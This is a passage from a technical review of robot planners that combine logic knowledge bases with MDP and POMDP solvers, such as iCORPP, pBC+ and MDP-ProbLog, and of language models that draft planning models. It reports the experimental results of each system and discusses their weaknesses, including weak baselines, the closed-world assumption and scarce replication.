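Zhang and Stone first tested iCORPP on a simulated robot that drove between rooms in an office, which the model represents as a grid of 30 cells. The robot received a reward of 50 for arriving and a penalty of 100 for getting lost, the same as for the courier. They set the clock to evening so that sunlight had no effect. The only outside fact that changed was the position of one person, who walked near the door of one room at a fifth of the robot's speed.

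The baseline had four fixed policies, one for each destination, which took no account of the walker. When the walker blocked the way, the robot tried to get past for a fixed time and then went round by the other route. iCORPP chose among 56 stored policies according to the destination and the walker's position. The average trip times, in seconds, were:

| Trip | Fixed policies | iCORPP |
|---|---|---|
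| Location 0 to 1 | 193.2 | 151.0 |
| Location 0 to 2 | 252.5 | 115.8 |
| Location 0 to 3 | 82.4 | 81.8 |
| Location 1 to 2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Location 1 to 3 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| Location 2 to 3 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

iCORPP more than halved the time of one trip and shortened another by about a fifth. It made no difference on the other four, because the walker stayed near one door. If all six trips were equally common, the average saving would be 24%.

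The baseline was weak. With a single walker, an ordinary MDP could include the walker's position as a variable, and it would then have 30 × 30 × 2 = 1,800 states. Value iteration can solve that easily, but the experiment did not include such a planner. The robot also reasoned only between trips, so the experiment did not test a restart during a trip.

When iCORPP had to compute its policies from scratch instead of looking them up, reasoning took 28% of the total time, driving took 72%, and solving the MDP took less than 1%. Reasoning probably took this long because of step 4, which needs 60 × 60 × 4 = 14,400 transition probabilities for 60 states and four actions.

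The evidence on sunlight is thinner. In two demonstration runs with a real robot on a sunny morning, the robot took the shorter route and got lost without iCORPP, but took the longer route and arrived with it. The researchers gave the robot the time and the weather directly.

### The dialogue test

The second task was to find out what someone wanted delivered. An order consisted of an item, a room and a person. The robot often misheard the answers, so the order was a hidden state and the problem was a POMDP. The reward was −1 for an open question such as "which room?", −2 for a yes-or-no question, 50 for a correct delivery and normally −100 for a wrong one.

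The knowledge base contained logical rules about who could order. Professors had to have paid, students had to have registered, and the robot assumed by default that anyone without a record had done neither. In the article's example, these rules allow three of five people to order. They kept the same proportion of possible orders in the experiment, reducing them from 40 to 24.

Each result is an average over at least 10,000 simulated conversations. Without the rules, the POMDP planner identified more than 90% of the orders at a cost of 14.3. A scripted policy that asked all the yes-or-no questions in rounds reached similar accuracy at a cost of about 44. With the rules, the planner's cost fell to 10.5 and its accuracy stayed the same.

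Adding probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that a person wants coffee in the morning, helped further. In one conversation with a real robot, such knowledge made "coffee, to the person's own office" the most likely order from the start. The robot confirmed the three details and delivered the coffee, whereas a robot that began with all orders equally likely asked five questions. The robot still needed to ask questions even with this knowledge, since one that never asked was right only 19% of the time.

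Zhang and Stone also gave the robot false knowledge by making its clock always wrong. Accuracy fell sharply when the penalty for a wrong delivery was only 10, because the robot asked few questions and relied on its prior. With a penalty of 100, it asked more and mostly recovered.

It could recover because a wrong clock only makes the true order less likely. A wrong logical fact is more serious. If a registered student is missing from the database, the default rule gives every order by that student a probability of 0 and the planner's model leaves those orders out, so no answer can lead the robot to the right one. The experiment did not cover this kind of error.

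The knowledge base can also supply more detailed rewards. In another test, the penalty for a wrong delivery depended on how similar the two items were and how far the robot would have to travel to correct the mistake. If two rooms were equally far from the shop, taking the right item to the wrong one incurred two thirds of the full penalty. Writing such a reward table by hand would mean entering 600 numbers. Over 100,000 trials, the robot made the fewest mistakes with the item least like the others and with the most distant room, as intended. A POMDP with one penalty for all mistakes showed no such pattern.

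### One language for both jobs

Wang and Lee's pBC+ covers static rules, actions, chance and reward in one description. Slightly simplified, some of its laws for the robot that moves blocks between rooms are:

```
caused Above(x, y) if OnTopOf(x, y)
caused Above(x, z) if Above(x, y) & Above(y, z)
caused At(x) = r   if Above(x, y) & At(y) = r

MoveTo(x, r) causes At(x) = r if MoveWorks
reward -1 after MoveTo(x, r)
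```

The first three are the static rules about towers from the previous section, and the second is recursive. `MoveWorks` is a random draw, and a separate declaration gives its probability.

Suppose block A stands on B and B stands on C, and the robot successfully moves C to the other room. The law for `MoveTo` changes only C's room. In the new state, the first law implies that A is above B and B is above C, the recursive law implies that A is above C, and the third law puts A and B in C's new room. If the robot moves B instead, another law takes B off C, and A moves with B.

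Each move costs 1, stacking is free, and getting all the blocks into the second room earns 10. If every move worked and the discount factor were 0.9, moving three blocks one by one would be worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (10 − 1) = 5.39. Stacking them first and moving the tower once would be worth 0.81 × (10 − 1) = 7.29.

Wang and Lee prove that a pBC+ description and a corresponding MDP give every sequence of states and actions the same probability and total reward, under any policy over a fixed number of steps. An MDP solver can therefore find the best policy for the description. The modeller writes only in pBC+. Their system, pbcplus2mdp, uses a logic reasoner to list the states, transition probabilities and rewards, and then runs an ordinary MDP solver on them.

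| Blocks | States | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 304 | 28 seconds |
| 5 | 2,512 | 10 minutes 24 seconds |
| 6 | 24,064 | over an hour |

With five blocks, the solver took only 2.5 seconds of the ten minutes. The reasoner took most of the time because it has to enumerate every possible world. The bottleneck is the same as in iCORPP, although a problem with 2,512 states is tiny for value iteration.

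MDP-ProbLog, a language by Bueno and colleagues, combines the two jobs more closely by using the logic program inside value iteration. In each sweep, the solver gives every state an extra reward equal to its current value times the discount factor. For each state and action, ProbLog then computes the probability of everything that has a reward. The sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its reward, is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

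For the courier, Midway is worth 45 after the first sweep, so in the second sweep it has a reward of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The action "long" has a reward of −10 and leads to Midway with probability 1, so its value is −10 + 40.5 = 30.5, as in the earlier table of sweeps.

ProbLog compiles the rules into a formula once and reuses it in every sweep, but the solver still has to evaluate the formula for every state and action. On a problem about marketing to people who influence one another, solving took 0.8 seconds in total with 16 states and five actions. With 256 states and 16 actions, it took 585 seconds, or about 13 seconds per sweep.

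Neither pbcplus2mdp nor MDP-ProbLog handles hidden states, so a courier modeled in either would never need to look, just as in the PPDDL version. The linked design can handle them because it can pass its prior to a POMDP solver.

### Language models as writers of planning models

All these systems need someone to write the rules. Wertheim and Brafman discuss two reasons this might be too hard. They dismiss the first, that most programmers lack the time or expertise, because one good model of a robot skill can serve many users and language models are getting better at writing models from descriptions. They take the second more seriously: perhaps no formal model can capture everything that matters in a complicated world. They think language models should help write the model, while a planner with a clear objective makes the decisions.

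The Prolog system of Saccon and colleagues follows this division. Its language model writes the initial state and fixed facts, then the actions, then the rewards, and each prompt includes what the model has written so far. The model also has to separate strict requirements from preferences. In the test where a robot arm offers blocks to a person building pillars, no two pillars may differ in height by more than one block. Breaking this rule brings a large penalty, while offering different kinds of block earns a bonus.

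The researchers tested 15 variants of three scenarios: the pillars, a vehicle crossing a factory, and a robot carrying balls between rooms. GPT-5-mini wrote a correct file every time. GPT-4o made mistakes in two or three cases (the paper's table and text disagree on the number). These were slips such as writing `ball3` for `ball3_position`, which an expert can easily find and correct.

The Prolog interpreter is the system's only automatic check, so a person has to read the file. Experts supply the probabilities because the language model can't. The interpreter may reject a misspelt name, but it would accept a courier file in which "go" succeeds with probability 0.09 instead of 0.9.

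A correct file doesn't guarantee a useful policy either. In two of the five factory tests, the vehicle completed its route without an emergency stop in only 1.5% and 7% of simulated runs, and Saccon and colleagues attribute this to the limited effect of the available actions. Size was also a problem, since building the MDP for the pillars took over 900 times as long with 1,024 states as with 64.

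*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household robot that helps a person who may drop things. A language model receives the current request, a list of 240 possible household actions and the person's recent habits, and predicts the next four tasks. A program discards invalid predictions, then combines the current task with the next one and translates both into an RDDL goal using fixed templates. PROST then plans the robot's actions.

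The language model chooses from ready-made goals, so it can't introduce a syntax error into the RDDL file. A wrong prediction would still make the robot prepare for a task that nobody wants. The researchers measured how many tasks the robot completed rather than how often the predictions were right.

On five pairs of tasks, such as making toast and coffee, the full system completed 84.78% of the tasks. PROST alone completed 57.06%, and the language model alone completed 20%. Accident numbers were closer, averaging 10.6 in 30 runs for the full system and 12.2 for PROST alone. The two differed mainly in recovery, with the full system recovering from 41 of its 53 accidents and PROST alone from 2 of 61.

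Much of this advantage probably came from the hand-designed rewards. The robot earned extra reward for keeping a mop near fragile objects and for picking such objects up itself. PROST alone had neither these rewards nor the language model's predictions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The tests ran in simulation, and the robot always knew the state.

PRISM verifies the rule lists of Arya and colleagues on each new map, which is the strictest check of the three systems. The language model first writes a list for a few small training maps. If PRISM finds that the list misses a requirement, the model receives the states where runs most often go wrong, the rule that applied there, and the risk of each available move. It then writes a new list, and this repeats for up to seven rounds. Finally, a search program tries small edits, such as deleting a rule or adding a condition.

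The researchers trained on randomly generated grids of up to 11 × 11 cells and tested on 42 grids of up to 20 × 20. PRISM verified the lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 on 91% of the test grids, compared with 77% for policies from reinforcement learning. PRISM's feedback improved the lists, since the language model reached only 76% with its first answers and 77% when it started again from the original prompt without PRISM's results.

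Human knowledge also played a large part, because the researchers wrote the conditions used in the rules, such as "this move brings the robot closer to the next goal". Decision trees that used these conditions passed 58% of the test grids, compared with 1% for trees that used the raw grid positions.

No list passed on long Pac-Man games of 50 or 100 moves. In the 50-move games, the requirement was only 0.009 looser than the best possible result. When no list passes, the robot can wait, or in some domains PRISM can compute a policy for that one case. Verifying a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds and writing a new one 808 seconds, so a list saves time only if the robot reuses it.

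PRISM detects mistakes in the rules but not in the model it checks them against. Suppose the courier must deliver with probability at least 0.75. A list that always takes the short route would pass, because the model gives that route a success rate of 0.8. If roadworks had cut the real rate to 0.6, the list would still pass until someone corrected the model.

### Objections to the joined systems

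iCORPP's rules, probabilities and rewards came from its designers. Even the detailed penalties for wrong deliveries came from an ordinary program that they wrote, because many logic systems, including the one they used, handle numerical rewards poorly. The advantage of a knowledge base is therefore not that it removes manual work. A rule about who may order a delivery can serve many tasks, but someone still has to write it and keep the database behind it up to date.

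Another objection is to the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the program can't establish as false. The courier's P-log program makes this assumption in the line `-sunlit :- not sunlit`. If the robot's clock failed and nobody had supplied a default time, the program could not show that the corridor was sunlit and would conclude that it was dark. On an ordinary morning, the robot would then take the short route, which is worth 20, instead of looking first, which is worth 36.2. Zhang and Stone accept the assumption because it gives every variable a value. They write that how to define the planner's states without it is an open question.

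iCORPP also plans as if the outside facts will stay as they are. Suppose the sky is cloudy when the courier sets out, but has a 30% chance of clearing before the robot reaches the corridor. The blinds are open with probability 2/3, so the chance of sunlight on arrival is 0.2, and the short route is worth 32. The long route, at 34.5, is better. But iCORPP would compute a chance of 0, value the short route at 50 and take it. A restart when the sun came out might be too late, because the robot could already be in the corridor. A planner with the sky in its state could allow for the change in advance, at the cost of the larger model that iCORPP was designed to avoid.

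Independent replications are scarce. Most results come from a system's own developers, who chose the tasks and often compared the system with simpler versions of itself. In the real-world test by Saccon and colleagues, two of the four participants had co-written the paper. Arya and colleagues have published their prompts, rule lists and scripts, which makes their experiments easier to repeat. The planning competitions gave probabilistic planners a common set of problems, but systems that join a planner to a knowledge base have had no such test, so it's unclear whether iCORPP or a pBC+ description would do better on the same task.
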